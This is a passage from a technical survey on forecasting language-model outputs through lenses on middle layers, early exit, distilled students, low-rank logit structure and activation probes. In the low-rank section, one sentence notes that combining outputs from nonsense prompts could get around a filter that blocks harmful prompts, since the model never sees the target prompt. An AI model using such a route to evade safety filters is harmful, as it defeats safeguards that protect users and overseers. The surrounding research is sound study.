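The vector b approximates the average of the missing corrections, and A translates the layer's encoding into the one the output matrix uses. Training adjusts only A and b, not the model, to minimise the average of KL(p‖q_ℓ), where p is the model's final distribution and q_ℓ is the lens's. Training doesn't use the word that actually comes next in the text, so the lens learns to match the model, including its mistakes.

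Training a tuned lens takes only 250 steps of about 262,000 tokens each. The tuned lens had much less bias than the logit lens, and its probabilities fitted the text better in every model family that Belrose and colleagues tested. A lens trained on LLaMA 13B worked nearly as well on Vicuna 13B, a chat model fine-tuned from LLaMA, as one trained on Vicuna. A new version of a target model may therefore not need a new lens.

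A trained lens could add its own predictions, such as common words when a layer contains little information. In *How Do LLMs Use Their Depth?*, Gupta, Yeung and colleagues (2026) tested for this by training a lens with the most frequent token's influence on the training reduced by a factor of a thousand. That token still dominated the early layers' predictions, which suggests that the bias toward common words comes from the model.

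### How early predictions settle

The *settling layer* of a token is the earliest layer after which the top prediction doesn't change. Suppose the top predictions in a six-layer model are, in order, "the", "a", "Paris", "London", "Paris" and "Paris". The settling layer is the fifth rather than the third, because the prediction changes to "London" at the fourth.

Gupta and colleagues cut off Wikipedia passages at random points and applied the tuned lens at every layer of GPT2-XL, Pythia-6.9B, Llama2-7B and Llama3-8B. Later layers replaced roughly 60% to 80% of the early top guesses. In Pythia-6.9B, more than 75% of the first layer's guesses were among the ten most frequent tokens, compared with about 33% of the final predictions. About 80% of these common guesses did not match the final prediction, and rare tokens proposed by the first layer were almost always wrong. A guess that matches the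 final prediction only a fifth of the time is about as accurate as the bigram table that Leviathan and colleagues tried as a drafter.

The tokens that become predictable first are mostly punctuation and grammatical words. In both Pythia-6.9B and Llama3-8B, when the final prediction was a determiner such as "the", it first became the top-ranked token around layer 5 of 32, on average. Nouns, verbs and adjectives first ranked top closer to layer 20. A token can lose the top rank after first reaching it, but Gupta and colleagues found the same order when they recorded the last time a token rose to the top.

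On multiple-choice questions, the early layers narrow down the format of the answer before the model settles on which answer to give. The letters A to D rise to the top ranks within about the first half of the network, and their order keeps changing after that. When Pythia-6.9B had to label reviews positive or negative, it ranked "positive" first, on average, until the last layer. Gupta and colleagues found support for this two-stage picture by inserting the activation vector from a review question at the same layer while the model was answering a multiple-choice question. The model still answered with a letter when they inserted the vector after an early layer, but answered "positive" or "negative" when they inserted it after a later one. A readout from the first half of the network can thus predict the kind of answer without predicting the answer itself.

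In recent models, many tokens settle in the late layers. In *Dancing Tokens on the Vocabulary Network from LLM Generation*, Hu (2026) applied the logit lens to six open models with 7 to 21 billion parameters as they continued nine prompts with greedy decoding. The share of tokens that settled only in the last quarter of the layers ranged from 33% in Llama-3.1-8B to 85% in gpt-oss-20B, and was above half in five of the six models. In gpt-oss-20B, which has 24 layers, half of the tokens settled at layer 21 or later (a median depth of 0.87, where 0 is the first layer and 1 is the last).

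These numbers come from only nine prompts on three topics, which Hu gave to the models as raw text, without the formatting that chat models expect. Llama-3.1-8B, the only model without further training for chat or reasoning, fell into a loop and used 45 different tokens in one run of 2,048 tokens. Repetitive text is easy to predict, which may explain some of the model's early settling. The plain logit lens can also make settling look later than it is, because a biased readout may keep giving the wrong token after the layer contains the information for the right one.

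Still, middle layers compare poorly with draft models. More than half of Qwen3-8B's tokens had not settled after three quarters of its layers, while the much smaller Qwen3-0.6B had an acceptance rate above 0.75 for the same target under greedy decoding. The comparison is rough, because the prompts differ and an unsettled prediction can happen to be right. But the small model has learned to turn its computation into a finished prediction, whereas a middle layer only has to produce something the next layer can use.

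### Tokens further ahead

An activation vector may contain information about more than the next token. *Future Lens* (Pal, Sun and colleagues, 2023) was an early attempt to read several later tokens from a single vector. Gupta and colleagues cite it among the evidence that language models plan ahead. The Medusa heads described above put a similar idea to practical use.

Answers to factual questions might also show planning. When Pythia-6.9B correctly gave a three-token answer, such as "New York City", the first token became the top-ranked prediction around layer 27 on average, the second around layer 20 and the third around layer 12. Gupta and colleagues suggest that the first token may take more layers because the model has to anticipate the rest of the answer. A simpler explanation for the later tokens is that "York" is easy to predict once the text contains "New", whether or not the model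 had planned it.

### Early exit as an algorithm

*Early exit* means stopping at a middle layer and using its prediction. It skips layers on each token, whereas stopping a chain of thought early skips whole tokens. *Confident Adaptive Language Modeling* (Schuster, Fisch and colleagues, 2022) introduced a version called CALM. After each layer, CALM computes a confidence score between 0 and 1. If the score meets a threshold, CALM outputs that layer's top token and skips the remaining layers. Otherwise it runs the next layer and checks again.

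Schuster and colleagues tried three scores. The first is the gap between the two highest token probabilities at the current layer. The second is the similarity between the activation vectors before and after the layer, since a vector that has stopped changing may also change little in later layers. For the third, they trained a small linear probe to predict whether the layer's top token matches the full model's.

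The first score can take a lot of computation because it requires multiplying by the output matrix. In Llama-3.1-8B, this matrix has 128,256 rows of 4,096 numbers, or about 0.53 billion weights, while an average layer has about 0.22 billion. Checking the probabilities after every layer would therefore take more than twice as much arithmetic as the layers themselves. The other two scores take almost no arithmetic, and the software can also reduce the total by checking less often.

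Skipping layers for one token creates a problem for later tokens. To process a new token at layer 10, the attention step needs the vectors that layer 9 produced for all earlier tokens. If one of those tokens exited at layer 4, its layer-9 vector doesn't exist. CALM copies the layer-4 vector to every skipped layer. Each skipped layer still applies its own attention weights to the copy, which takes less computation than running the whole layer.

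To measure the damage from copying, Schuster and colleagues ran an *oracle*, a test procedure that uses information a real system would not have. It compared each layer's top token with the final layer's and exited at the first match, so every token was the final layer's choice given the text so far, and only the copied vectors could cause errors. They tested an 8-layer model that writes news summaries and scored its output with ROUGE-L, which measures overlap with a reference summary. The oracle scored 38.24 using an average of 1.53 layers per token, and the full model scored 38.32. The score fell to 23.02 when they copied the attention step's inputs, already computed at the exit layer, instead of recomputing them at each skipped layer.

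Equal ROUGE-L scores don't show that the summaries were the same, and small differences can grow. A wrong token early in the text does more damage than one near the end because more text depends on it. CALM therefore starts with a strict threshold and relaxes it as the text gets longer. At position t of an output with maximum length N, the threshold is

0.9λ + 0.1·e^(−τt/N)

where λ sets the overall strictness and τ the speed of the decline. With λ = 0.8 and τ = 4, it falls from 0.82 at the start to about 0.72 at the end.

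Developers can also choose the threshold to meet a fidelity target. They pick a measure of how much two texts differ, the average difference they will tolerate, and a confidence level such as 95%. CALM then compares early-exit outputs with full outputs on a set of calibration prompts and selects a threshold that meets the target at that confidence level. This comparison doesn't require reference answers. The guarantee covers the average over new prompts of the same kind, so a single output may still differ a lot. Another version of the procedure limits the loss in quality, measured against reference answers. With these methods, CALM made text generation up to three times as fast.

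CALM needs a model trained with a prediction loss at every layer. *LayerSkip* (2024), from researchers at Meta and several universities, also changes the training. It randomly drops layers, later ones more often than earlier ones, and trains all layers to work with the same output matrix. The resulting model generates text by self-speculation, in which the early layers draft tokens and the full model checks them. The check reuses the draft's activations, so only the remaining layers have to run. Generation was up to 2.16 times as fast as ordinary decoding on news summaries and 1.82 times as fast on code. Both methods predict the output of the retrained model, which may differ from the original model's.

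### How much depth there is to save

Nobody can tell from a middle layer alone that a prediction has settled. It may stay the same for five layers and change in the sixth, and the only way to be certain is to run the rest of the network, which saves no computation. A rule that waits for a stable prediction can therefore save at most the computation after the settling layer. Exiting earlier can also give the right output, as at the third layer in the "Paris" example, but only because the prediction changes back later. Rules used in practice have to rely on confidence, so they stop too early on some tokens and too late on others.

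Even the upper bound is low for recent models. Five models in Hu's sample use all their parameters on every token, and the layers above each model's average settling layer hold only 7% to 24% of its parameters.

Wei, Du and colleagues (2026), in *The Diminishing Returns of Early-Exit Decoding in Modern LLMs*, found that a different oracle saved even less computation. At each layer, they compared the logits with those of the final layer and exited if the two were similar enough. They then looked for the similarity threshold that skipped the most layers while lowering accuracy by at most about five percentage points. The table gives the results for 100 multiple-choice exam questions from MMLU and 100 school math problems from GSM8K.

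| Model | Year | MMLU: layers skipped | MMLU: accuracy, full → early exit | GSM8K: layers skipped | GSM8K: accuracy, full → early exit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama2-7B | 2023 | 4.69% | 0.41 → 0.38 | 2.13% | 0.21 → 0.17 |
| Llama3-8B | 2024 | 0.18% | 0.54 → 0.52 | 0.04% | 0.37 → 0.33 |
| Llama4-Scout | 2025 | 0.32% | 0.76 → 0.73 | 0.18% | 0.85 → 0.82 |
| Qwen2-7B | 2024 | 0.00% | 0.24 → 0.24 | 0.00% | 0.53 → 0.53 |
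| Qwen3-8B | 2025 | 0.10% | 0.41 → 0.39 | 0.62% | 0.54 → 0.51 |
| gpt-oss-20B | 2025 | 7.26% | 0.74 → 0.69 | 4.48% | 0.61 → 0.57 |

Wei and colleagues conclude that early exit works less well on newer generations of models. The Llama models fit this pattern, but gpt-oss-20B is among the newest and allows the largest saving. Further training also seems to reduce the potential for early exit. In the published training snapshots of Pythia-12B, the middle layers became less similar to the last one as training went on. The logits of the instruction-tuned Qwen3-4B approached their final values at later layers than those of the base version.

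The results for gpt-oss-20B seem to contradict Hu's, since its tokens settled later than those of any other model in that sample. Wei and colleagues offer a likely explanation. The model's logits as a whole are already close to their final values in early layers, but small differences between competing tokens keep changing the ranking. These changes barely affect a similarity score, but they entirely determine the settling layer. For predicting the next token under greedy decoding, only the ranking matters.

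Other kinds of early exit could also save more than the table shows. Wei and colleagues read the middle layers with the model's own output matrix, without any training. In Qwen2-7B, this readout bore little or no resemblance to the final logits in most layers, so the 0% may reflect a failure of the logit lens as much as a lack of early information. They acknowledge that fine-tuning or extra prediction heads can improve early exit. This may partly explain why the oracle of Schuster and colleagues could skip about 80% of the layers, although their model was also much smaller and older and had an easier task.

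*SimLens* (Ma, Zheng and colleagues, 2025) improves the readout without training by keeping all the layers and dropping most of the tokens. It is for questions with a one-token answer, such as a letter or "yes". At a chosen layer, the method keeps only the activations of the first token of the input and the last token of the prompt, where the answer will appear, and runs those two through the remaining layers. If a prompt has 500 tokens and the cut comes after layer 20 of 32, the total computation is about 63% of a full run, because the last 12 layers process only two tokens.

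On LLaMA-7B and Vicuna-7B, SimLens averaged 68.4% accuracy at its best layers, compared with 25.2% for a direct readout from the same layers. This comparison makes the direct readout look worse than it is. The direct readout got 0% on yes-or-no questions with LLaMA-7B, which is only possible if its top token was usually neither "yes" nor "no". Ma and colleagues scored only the permitted answers in tests on three newer models, and the two methods' accuracies at their best layers differed by at most 1.1 percentage points. SimLens usually reached its best accuracy a few layers earlier.

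Ma and colleagues trained a linear approximation of SimLens to decide at which layer to stop. The combined system, SimExit, stops once the approximation's probabilities are concentrated on a few tokens. It was 1.15 times as fast as the full model at its most accurate settings, and 1.40 times as fast when they allowed accuracy to fall by up to one percentage point. They measured this only on LLaMA-7B and Vicuna-7B, both from 2023.

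### When a middle layer has a different answer

An intermediate layer can be more accurate than the model's final output, which makes it a worse predictor of that output. When Ma and colleagues tested Llama-3.1-8B on yes-or-no questions, the full model got 63.0% right and a logit lens at layer 29 got 71.9%. The lens must therefore have mispredicted the model's answer on at least 8.9% of the questions.

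Datta, Marreddy and colleagues (2026) studied a more extreme case in *From Early Encoding to Late Suppression*. They asked Llama, Qwen and Gemma models with 2 to 9 billion parameters how often a letter occurs in a word, with prompts such as "The number of 'i's in 'distribution' is". The correct answer was 1, 2 or 3 equally often, and most models did little better than the 33% expected from random guessing. Qwen and Gemma models mostly answered "1" regardless of the word.

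The correct count was nevertheless present in the activations. Datta and colleagues trained linear probes to read it at the last token of the word. In most layers, the probes were right more than 80% of the time on words outside their training data. They were right whether or not the model went on to answer correctly. The probes did somewhat worse at the last token of the prompt, where the model produces its answer.

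Datta and colleagues used the logit lens on about 100 prompts that each model got wrong, tracking the gap between the probability of the model's eventual answer and that of the correct one across layers. The gap grew most in the last layers. The final layer raised the probability of the model's habitual answer by about 30 percentage points in Qwen2.5-3B and about 7 in LLaMA3.2-3B. Because they looked only at wrong answers, the gap had to end up positive, but it could have opened at any layer. Larger and instruction-tuned models showed the same pattern.

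Datta and colleagues describe this as late layers suppressing an answer the model has already computed. The probes alone can't establish that, because they were trained on the correct counts and may pick up information the model never uses to answer. The logit lens results show that the correct answer lost probability relative to the wrong one, but don't show that it was ever the top prediction. The probe would be useless for predicting the model's output either way. If a model always answers "1" and the three counts are equally common, a probe that always finds the correct count matches the model on only a third of the prompts, while always predicting "1" matches it every time.

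## Distilled students as stand-ins for their teachers

In *distillation*, developers train a small model, the *student*, to imitate a larger one, the *teacher*. The student then runs without the teacher, whereas reading a middle layer requires running part of the target model, and a draft model needs the target to correct its mistakes. By the 2N rule, a student with 0.5 billion parameters needs about 1/28 as much arithmetic per token as a teacher with 14 billion. Developers usually judge a student by its task scores rather than by how closely its outputs match the teacher's.

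### Learning from probabilities or from text

In the standard form of distillation, the student learns from the teacher's probabilities. The loss for each training example is

L = −α · log q(y) − (1 − α) · τ² · Σ p_τ · log q_τ

where p is the teacher's distribution, q is the student's, and y is the correct answer. The subscript τ means that both models' logits are divided by a temperature τ before the conversion into probabilities. The number α sets how much the correct answer counts. With α = 0 the student learns only from the teacher, and at τ = 1 the loss then equals KL(p‖q) plus a constant. A higher temperature flattens the distributions, so that unlikely tokens matter more in training. At τ = 2, for example, the probabilities (0.7, 0.2, 0.1) become about (0.52, 0.28, 0.20).

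Developers can also train the student on text that the teacher has written, which works even if a company sells access to a model's answers but hides its probabilities. The loss is −log Q(text), where Q is the probability that the student gives to the whole text. The text shows which tokens the teacher wrote but gives no direct information about the alternatives. Many sampled answers to the same prompt would reveal the teacher's probabilities through their frequencies, and on average this loss is lowest when the student's distribution is identical to the teacher's. With one answer per prompt, the student gets only a single sample. If the teacher used greedy decoding, its runner-up tokens never appear.

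A student trained only on text written by people or by the teacher can go wrong when generating its own text, because one odd token can lead to a context unlike anything in its training data. Generalized knowledge distillation therefore adds text generated by the student to the training data and uses the teacher's probabilities on that text as targets. Another variant minimises the reverse divergence, KL(student‖teacher), which heavily penalises the student for assigning substantial probability to tokens that are very unlikely under the teacher. A student too small to match the whole distribution then tends to concentrate on the teacher's most likely outputs and give too little probability to rarer ones.

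### Accuracy and agreement

If one model answers a fraction a of the questions correctly and another answers a fraction b correctly, they agree on at least a + b − 1 of the questions and at most 1 − |a − b|. So two models that are each 80% accurate may agree on only 60% of the questions, as in the earlier example. If the questions are yes-or-no and the two models make their mistakes independently, they agree on 68%.

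Because of the same bounds, a model can look like a good copy of another model it wasn't trained to imitate. Samuel Stanton and colleagues give an example in *Does Knowledge Distillation Really Work?* A model with 95% accuracy agrees with any 75% model on at least 70% of cases, and with any 55% model on at most 60%, even if all three were trained separately. To control for this, they train a second student in the same way from a different teacher, and check whether the real student agrees with its own teacher any more than the control does.

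### Students that could have matched their teachers

Stanton and colleagues ran an early, careful test of fidelity, mostly on image classifiers. They set α = 0 and measured how often teacher and student gave the same top label to new images. For a small network that recognises handwritten digits, a student with the same architecture as its teacher agreed with it more than 99% of the time, given enough training images.

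A larger network, which sorts small photos into 100 categories, was much harder to copy. The student again had the same architecture as the teacher, so copying the teacher's weights would have given perfect agreement. Yet agreement stayed below 80%, even with 50,000 artificial images added to the training data. When the teacher was a group of five such networks whose probabilities were averaged, the best training recipe reached 86% agreement. The control students, trained on a different teacher, often agreed with the group nearly as much. Much of the agreement must therefore have come from both models being good at the task.

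The student failed to match its teacher even on the images it was trained on. In a simplified experiment where the student had the same architecture as its teacher, agreement on the training images was 79% after 300 passes through the data and only 83% after 5,000. A perfect solution existed, since the student could have had the teacher's exact weights, but training could not find it from a distant starting point. Stanton and colleagues showed this by starting the student from a mixture of random weights and the teacher's final weights. Training still got stuck at a poor solution when the teacher's weights made up 25% of the mixture, but agreement rose to nearly 100% when they made up 37.5%.

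Heavily altering the training images made it harder for the student to match its teacher during training, but in some cases improved their agreement on new images.

One of their tests used LSTMs, an older type of network, to label film reviews as positive or negative. The teacher was right on 79.4% of reviews and the student on 80.4%, and they agreed on 86.5%. With only two labels, these three numbers determine how often the student repeated the teacher's mistakes. It gave the same label on about 92% of the reviews the teacher got right, but on only 65% of those it got wrong. With a five-network teacher, the student repeated 77% of the teacher's mistakes. A single agreement rate doesn't show this difference, because the teacher gets most reviews right.

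More data helps a student match its teacher, up to a point. In *Revisiting Knowledge Distillation*, Lanzillotta, Sarnthein and colleagues (2025) trained image classifiers on up to twenty times as many images as their teachers had seen. As the data grew, the students' agreement with their teachers on training images and on new images converged. The gap between the two shrank roughly in inverse proportion to the square root of the amount of data, so four times the data about halved it. But they converged on a value below 100%, even when the student was larger than the teacher. Lanzillotta and colleagues warn that they had not optimised the training settings, especially for the smaller networks, so the limit might be higher with better training.

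A higher temperature also made students more accurate on new images but lowered their agreement with the teacher on the training images. A developer who tunes the temperature for accuracy may therefore get a student that matches the teacher less closely.

### Language-model students

In *On the Generalization vs Fidelity Paradox in Knowledge Distillation*, Ramesh, Sengupta and Chakraborty measured agreement between student and teacher language models. The students had 0.5 to 7 billion parameters and the teachers 3 to 14 billion, all from the Qwen-2.5 and Llama-3 families. The researchers compared each distilled student with the same small model after ordinary fine-tuning on reference answers. The table shows some of their results, in percent. AddSub and MultiArith are sets of school math problems like GSM8K, and ARC contains science exam questions.

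| Student and teacher | Task | Teacher's accuracy | Student's accuracy before distillation | Agreement before | Agreement after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 0.5B and 14B | AddSub | 89.4 | 74.7 | 71.4 | 81.8 |
| Qwen 0.5B and 14B | MultiArith | 96.2 | 76.2 | 73.7 | 84.7 |
| Qwen 0.5B and 14B | ARC, easy | 96.9 | 67.0 | 66.5 | 70.7 |
| Qwen 0.5B and 14B | ARC, challenge | 92.4 | 50.9 | 50.9 | 54.4 |
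| Llama 1B and 8B | MultiArith | 94.5 | 64.0 | 62.5 | 71.5 |
| Llama 1B and 8B | GSM8K | 58.8 | 12.4 | 12.7 | 14.0 |

Distillation raised agreement in every row, but this doesn't show that the students learned anything particular to their teachers. Before distillation, agreement was always close to the student's accuracy, as one would expect if the two models agreed mostly when both were right. On MultiArith, the Qwen student's agreement rose by 11 points and its accuracy by 10 to 15, depending on the method, so learning to solve more problems correctly could explain the whole increase in agreement. On GSM8K, where the teacher was wrong 41% of the time, the student gave the same answer as the teacher on only one problem in seven.

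Some of the disagreement may be due to chance. The evaluation settings suggest that the models sampled their answers at temperature 1, in which case two runs of the teacher on the same question would sometimes give different answers too.

The study reports weak correlations between agreement and performance, the strongest of which was −0.63, on MultiArith. If performance here meant raw accuracy, more accurate students would have agreed less with their teachers. That can hardly be true, since a teacher that solves 96% of the problems has to agree more with students that solve more of them. The correlation probably concerns each student's improvement through distillation. The smallest students improved most and had the most room left to disagree.

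Ramesh and colleagues also used BLEU, a score for shared word sequences, to compare the reasoning that teacher and student wrote out. For the Qwen pair on GSM8K, distillation raised the score from 47.3 to 51.4. The score is a poor guide to whether the answers match. In one example, a student wrote steps very similar to its teacher's but computed 28 × 4 as 56 and reached a different answer. In another, the two reached the same answer by unrelated steps.

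A stand-in should also be uncertain where the teacher is uncertain. Cui and Pei (2026) tested this in *How Is Uncertainty Propagated in Knowledge Distillation?*, with GPT-2 as the teacher and the smaller DistilGPT2 as the student. They sampled several complete answers to each biomedical question, converted each answer into a vector representing its meaning, and measured how widely the vectors spread. Students trained on one sampled answer per question gave answers that varied noticeably less than the teacher's. But in a second experiment, in which 20 students shared the same training answers and starting weights, the students' answers varied slightly more than the teacher's. Whether students' answers vary too little or too much seems to depend on the setup.

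The students also matched the teacher's variability poorly. A student trained on one teacher answer per question had an R² of 0.07, where 1 would be a perfect match. Training on five teacher answers per question, weighted by how variable each model was, raised this to 0.15, about the same as for a model fine-tuned without distillation. Small changes to the starting weights could make students of the same teacher differ considerably. GPT-2 dates from 2019 and is tiny by current standards, so these numbers may not carry over to larger models.

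None of these experiments measured whether students refuse the prompts that their teachers refuse. A student trained only on math problems or biomedical questions has had little chance to learn which prompts its teacher refuses.

### How much unrelated models agree

Two models can make the same mistakes even if neither learned from the other. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compares the multiple-choice answers of 349 models from one public leaderboard and 71 from another. When both models in a pair from the first leaderboard got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 42% of the time on average, compared with 13% if they had chosen randomly among the wrong options. On the second leaderboard, the figures were 60% and 33%.

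Pairs from the same company or with the same architecture agreed more. More accurate models also shared more of their errors, even after Kim and colleagues accounted for company and architecture. A concurrent study they cite, by Goel and colleagues (2025), reached the same conclusion with a measure that adjusts for accuracy and uses the probabilities of all the answer options. It can be hard to be sure that two models are unrelated. For example, Google's text-unicorn and Writer's palmyra-x-v3 chose the same wrong option on 99.87% of the questions they both missed, though nobody has publicly stated a connection between them.

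Random choice is a weak baseline here because some wrong options are more tempting than others. Errors in the answer key would also produce agreement, since two models that both choose the right answer would both count as wrong. This could partly explain why agreement rises with accuracy.

When models all get a question wrong, how much they agree on the wrong answer varies widely by question. *LLMs and the Madness of Crowds* (2024) identified 160 questions from a large exam benchmark that all 37 tested models got wrong. Across these questions, the share of models choosing the most popular wrong answer was spread about evenly between 23%, the level expected from random choice, and 100%.

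*Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) reported that models which miss a question pick the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. This figure may not be comparable with the pairwise rates. If it measures the share of failing models that chose the most popular wrong option, a question missed by only two models scores at least 50%, even if they chose different options. The study also found another sign of shared errors. A majority vote among 15 models was right on 84.3% of the questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5% and at least one model was right on 98.4%.

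An off-the-shelf model with accuracy similar to the target's is therefore a serious alternative to a distilled student for predicting the target, and it requires no training. But it predicts the target's mistakes less well than these rates suggest, because they exclude every question that the target gets wrong and the off-the-shelf model gets right.

### Predicting one prompt from others

Besides training a simpler student, researchers can look for simple patterns in the teacher's outputs. *Sequences of Logits Reveal the Low Rank Structure of Language Models* (Golowich, Liu and Shetty, 2025) arranges a model's outputs in a large table. Each row stands for a prompt h, and each column stands for a possible continuation f and a next token z. The entry is the log of the probability the model assigns to z after reading h and then f, minus the average log probability over all possible next tokens.

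The *rank* of a table is the number of rows needed to build all the others as weighted sums. If the rank were 3, the rows for three suitable prompts would be enough. Once you knew the three weights for a new prompt, you could calculate the model's response to that prompt after any continuation without running the model on it. The exact rank of real tables is not that small, but Golowich and colleagues found that tables of much lower rank approximate them well. They used up to 10,000 prompts and as many continuations, with the 50 most likely tokens for each continuation.

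For a single next token, the network's design limits the rank, because the output matrix computes all logits from one vector of a few thousand numbers. This limit doesn't explain why the pattern extends to longer continuations. The pattern is also absent when training begins and appears early in pretraining, so the model must learn it from the data.

Golowich and colleagues used the pattern to generate text. They express a target prompt h* as a weighted sum of other prompts, which can be strings of nonsense, and then estimate the model's response to the target prompt as

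L(z | h*, f) ≈ c₁ · L(z | h₁, f) + c₂ · L(z | h₂, f) + …

At each step, the method runs the model on every nonsense prompt followed by the text generated so far, combines the results with the weights c, and draws the next token. On OLMo-1B, an open model with about a billion parameters, this produced coherent continuations of the target prompt. Its distributions were closer to the model's real ones than those of strong baselines, such as earlier versions of the model saved during training. The method could also get around a filter that blocks harmful prompts, since the model never receives the target prompt while generating text.

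The method does not save computation, because combining 100 nonsense prompts takes 100 runs of the model for each token instead of one. The approximation also has no natural stopping point, since each added component improves the prediction a little. For OLMo-7B, the importance of each further component (its singular value) declines slowly, and the hundredth is still about a twelfth of the first.

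The result has more promising implications for students. Golowich and colleagues proved that a model with exactly low rank is equivalent to a much simpler network, which keeps a short list of numbers as its memory and updates them with a fixed linear rule for each token. *Provably Learning from Modern Language Models via Low Logit Rank* (2025) makes low rank its main assumption about language models.

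How easily one can learn such a network depends on one's access to the teacher. Some of these networks compute a noisy parity, meaning whether a hidden selection of earlier bits contains an odd number of ones, with occasional random errors. Researchers believe that no efficient method can learn this from sampled text alone. Golowich and colleagues give an efficient algorithm, with a proof that it works, for a learner that can choose its own prompts and see the logits. The proof assumes the low-rank description, which is only approximately true of real models.

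## Forecasting answers and success from prompt activations

A probe on the target's prompt activations can forecast the result before the target writes any of its answer, whereas even a small student has to write its whole answer first. The target reads the prompt, and the probe turns one of the resulting activation vectors into a forecast, for example that the target will choose option B or that the program it is about to write will fail.

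The option a model will choose is a fact about the model alone, so a correct forecast of it counts as fidelity. Whether the model will succeed also depends on the right answer. Someone who knows a model will fail still doesn't know what it will write, but can send the question to a better model.

### Training the probe

A probe is trained on recorded runs of the target model. Each record pairs the activation vector at the last prompt token, taken from one or more layers, with a label for what the model did. Labels for the chosen option or a formatting mistake come straight from the output, but labels for success require an answer key or, for code, a set of tests.

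The last prompt token is a natural place to probe, because attention can bring information from the whole prompt there and the first word of the answer depends on its vector. Ashok and May (2025), in *Language Models Can Predict Their Own Behavior*, tested probes at every token of the questions in a reading-comprehension dataset. Probes on the first quarter of the tokens did little better than chance. Fidelity rose steadily over the later tokens and jumped at the final ones.

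The probe is usually a logistic regression, which converts the activation vector h into a probability:

p = 1 / (1 + e^−(w·h + b))

Training adjusts the weights w and the number b so that p is high for prompts that lead to the behaviour and low for the others. Moreno Cencerrado, Gonzalvez Hawthorne and colleagues (2025), in *No Answer Needed*, used an even simpler method. They set w to the difference between the average vector of the questions a model answered correctly and the average vector of those it got wrong. This worked well with 160 trivia questions, and as well with 2,560 as with 48,540. Computing w took less than three minutes on an ordinary processor, while running the six target models took about 160 hours on graphics chips.

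Researchers also have to choose which layer to probe. Early layers usually do poorly, and the best one tends to be between the middle and the end. If a researcher tries 30 layers and reports the best test score, the result will be too high, because some layer will do well by luck. Di Cicco (2026), in *Code Correctness Is Linearly Decodable from LLM Hidden States Before Generation*, avoided this with nested cross-validation. For each of 50 random splits, Di Cicco set aside a fifth of the tasks, chose the layer using only the rest, and then scored the finished probe once on the tasks set aside. Layer 30 of 36 was chosen most often, in 16 splits, but its neighbours scored almost the same, so the choice made little difference here.

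### When to abstain

Ashok and May let their probe abstain when it is unsure. They set the confidence threshold to the lowest value at which the probe is right on at least 90% of the validation prompts where its highest probability meets the threshold. Suppose there are 1,000 validation prompts. At a threshold of 0.80, 400 prompts qualify and the probe is right on 352 of them, or 88%, which is too low. At 0.85, 300 qualify and it is right on 273, or 91%. If these are the only two candidates, the threshold is 0.85 and the probe covers about 30% of prompts. The target answers the rest as usual. If no threshold reaches 90%, the probe never makes a prediction.

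Ashok and May describe this as conformal prediction. In its standard form, the method gives each validation prompt an error score, which is 1 minus the probability that the probe gave to the true label. With 999 validation prompts and a tolerated error rate of 10%, the cut-off is the 900th smallest score. For a new prompt, the method outputs every label whose score is at or below the cut-off. This set is mathematically guaranteed to contain the true label with a probability of at least 90%, because the true label's score is equally likely to take any of the 1,000 places when ranked with the validation scores.

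The proof assumes that the validation prompts and the new prompt are *exchangeable*, meaning that every order of arrival was equally likely. The assumption fails if the new prompts come from a different source or if the developer has updated the target model since validation.

Even when the guarantee holds, it doesn't ensure the 90% fidelity that Ashok and May want on prompts where the probe makes a prediction. It applies to all prompts together, and a prompt counts as a miss if no label passes the threshold. A probe that abstains on 63% of prompts has an empty set for each of them, so its set contains the true label at most 37% of the time. For the prompts where the probe does predict, the threshold gives only an estimate of fidelity from past data. If the probe got 18 of 20 validation prompts right, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 68% to 99%. In one of Ashok and May's tests,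 fidelity on the prompts where the probe predicted was as low as 84%. The calibration procedure of CALM, the early-exit method, adds a safety margin for this kind of sampling error.

### Answers before the reasoning

In the main experiment, Llama-3.1-8B wrote a short explanation and then gave its answer. The probe used activations from layer 18 of 32 at the end of the prompt to predict that answer. Ashok and May tested this on 27 classification datasets covering multiple-choice questions, sentiment, news topics, toxic comments and fact-checking. They reduced every multiple-choice question to two options, the right one and a randomly selected wrong one.

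When the probe made a prediction for every question, its fidelity was 88% on ARC, the set of school science questions, but much lower on MMLU, medical exam questions and questions about everyday physics. With the threshold for abstaining, it covered 37% of the multiple-choice questions on average.

Across the 27 datasets, the combined system of probe and target cut computation by 65% on average, and the smallest reduction was 4.7%. Accuracy fell by at most 1.34 percentage points on any dataset and rose by 0.46 points on average. On 14 datasets, the system cut computation by 63% with no loss of accuracy.

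These savings are measured in forward passes, and reading the whole prompt counts as one pass. Suppose a prompt has 300 tokens and the explanation has 60. Skipping the explanation saves 59 of 60 passes, but only a sixth of the arithmetic under the 2N rule, or about half if the software also stops at layer 18. The time saved is closer to the published figure, because a model takes much longer per token to generate text than to read a prompt.

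The small accuracy losses also don't mean that the probe reproduced the target's answers. In the experiments, the probe tended to mispredict the target on questions that the target got wrong, and when such a question has only two options, the misprediction is the right answer.

Ashok and May trained further probes to predict other behaviour:

- **Declining to answer.** They told the model to abstain from unanswerable questions and to refuse malicious requests. The probes covered 83% of the requests and, on two sets of questions, 44% and just over 15%. Fidelity was above 90% on the covered prompts.
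- **Format errors.** The model had to answer in exactly three bullet points or in JSON, a format for structured data. JSON errors were harder to predict. The probe covered a little over 8% of prompts on two of the three datasets and abstained on the whole of the third. The fidelity of 84% comes from this test.
- **Low confidence.** One probe predicted whether the model would say that it was unsure, and another whether it would give its own words low probabilities. Coverage was typically around 4%. For the second probe, Ashok and May kept only the most and least confident quarters of the answers, which makes the task easier than it would be in practice.

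Probes also worked on datasets outside their training data. For each multiple-choice and sentiment dataset, Ashok and May trained and calibrated a probe on the others of the same kind. On average, the system saved 81% and lost 2.3 points of accuracy. On OpenBookQA, another set of science questions, it saved 68% and lost 0.4 points. Larger savings together with larger losses may mean that the thresholds were too lenient for the new data, although the averages cover different datasets. All the new datasets were of a familiar type, so the results are weak evidence of how probes handle unfamiliar inputs in general.

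Fidelity was consistently higher for the 70-billion-parameter Llama model than for those with 3 and 8 billion. Fidelity was slightly lower for longer answers, but the correlation was only −0.06, so length explains less than half a percent of the variation. The explanations were short, and the experiments did not cover reasoning that runs to thousands of tokens.

Ashok and May compared their system only with the full run, and their probes only with chance. They did not test a classifier that has never seen the target's activations. Such a classifier could also predict many of the target's answers, because the answer to a question like "Is this review positive?" is mostly in the review. They also did not test telling the target to answer at once without an explanation, which is another prediction method that takes little compute.

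### Success in mathematics and code

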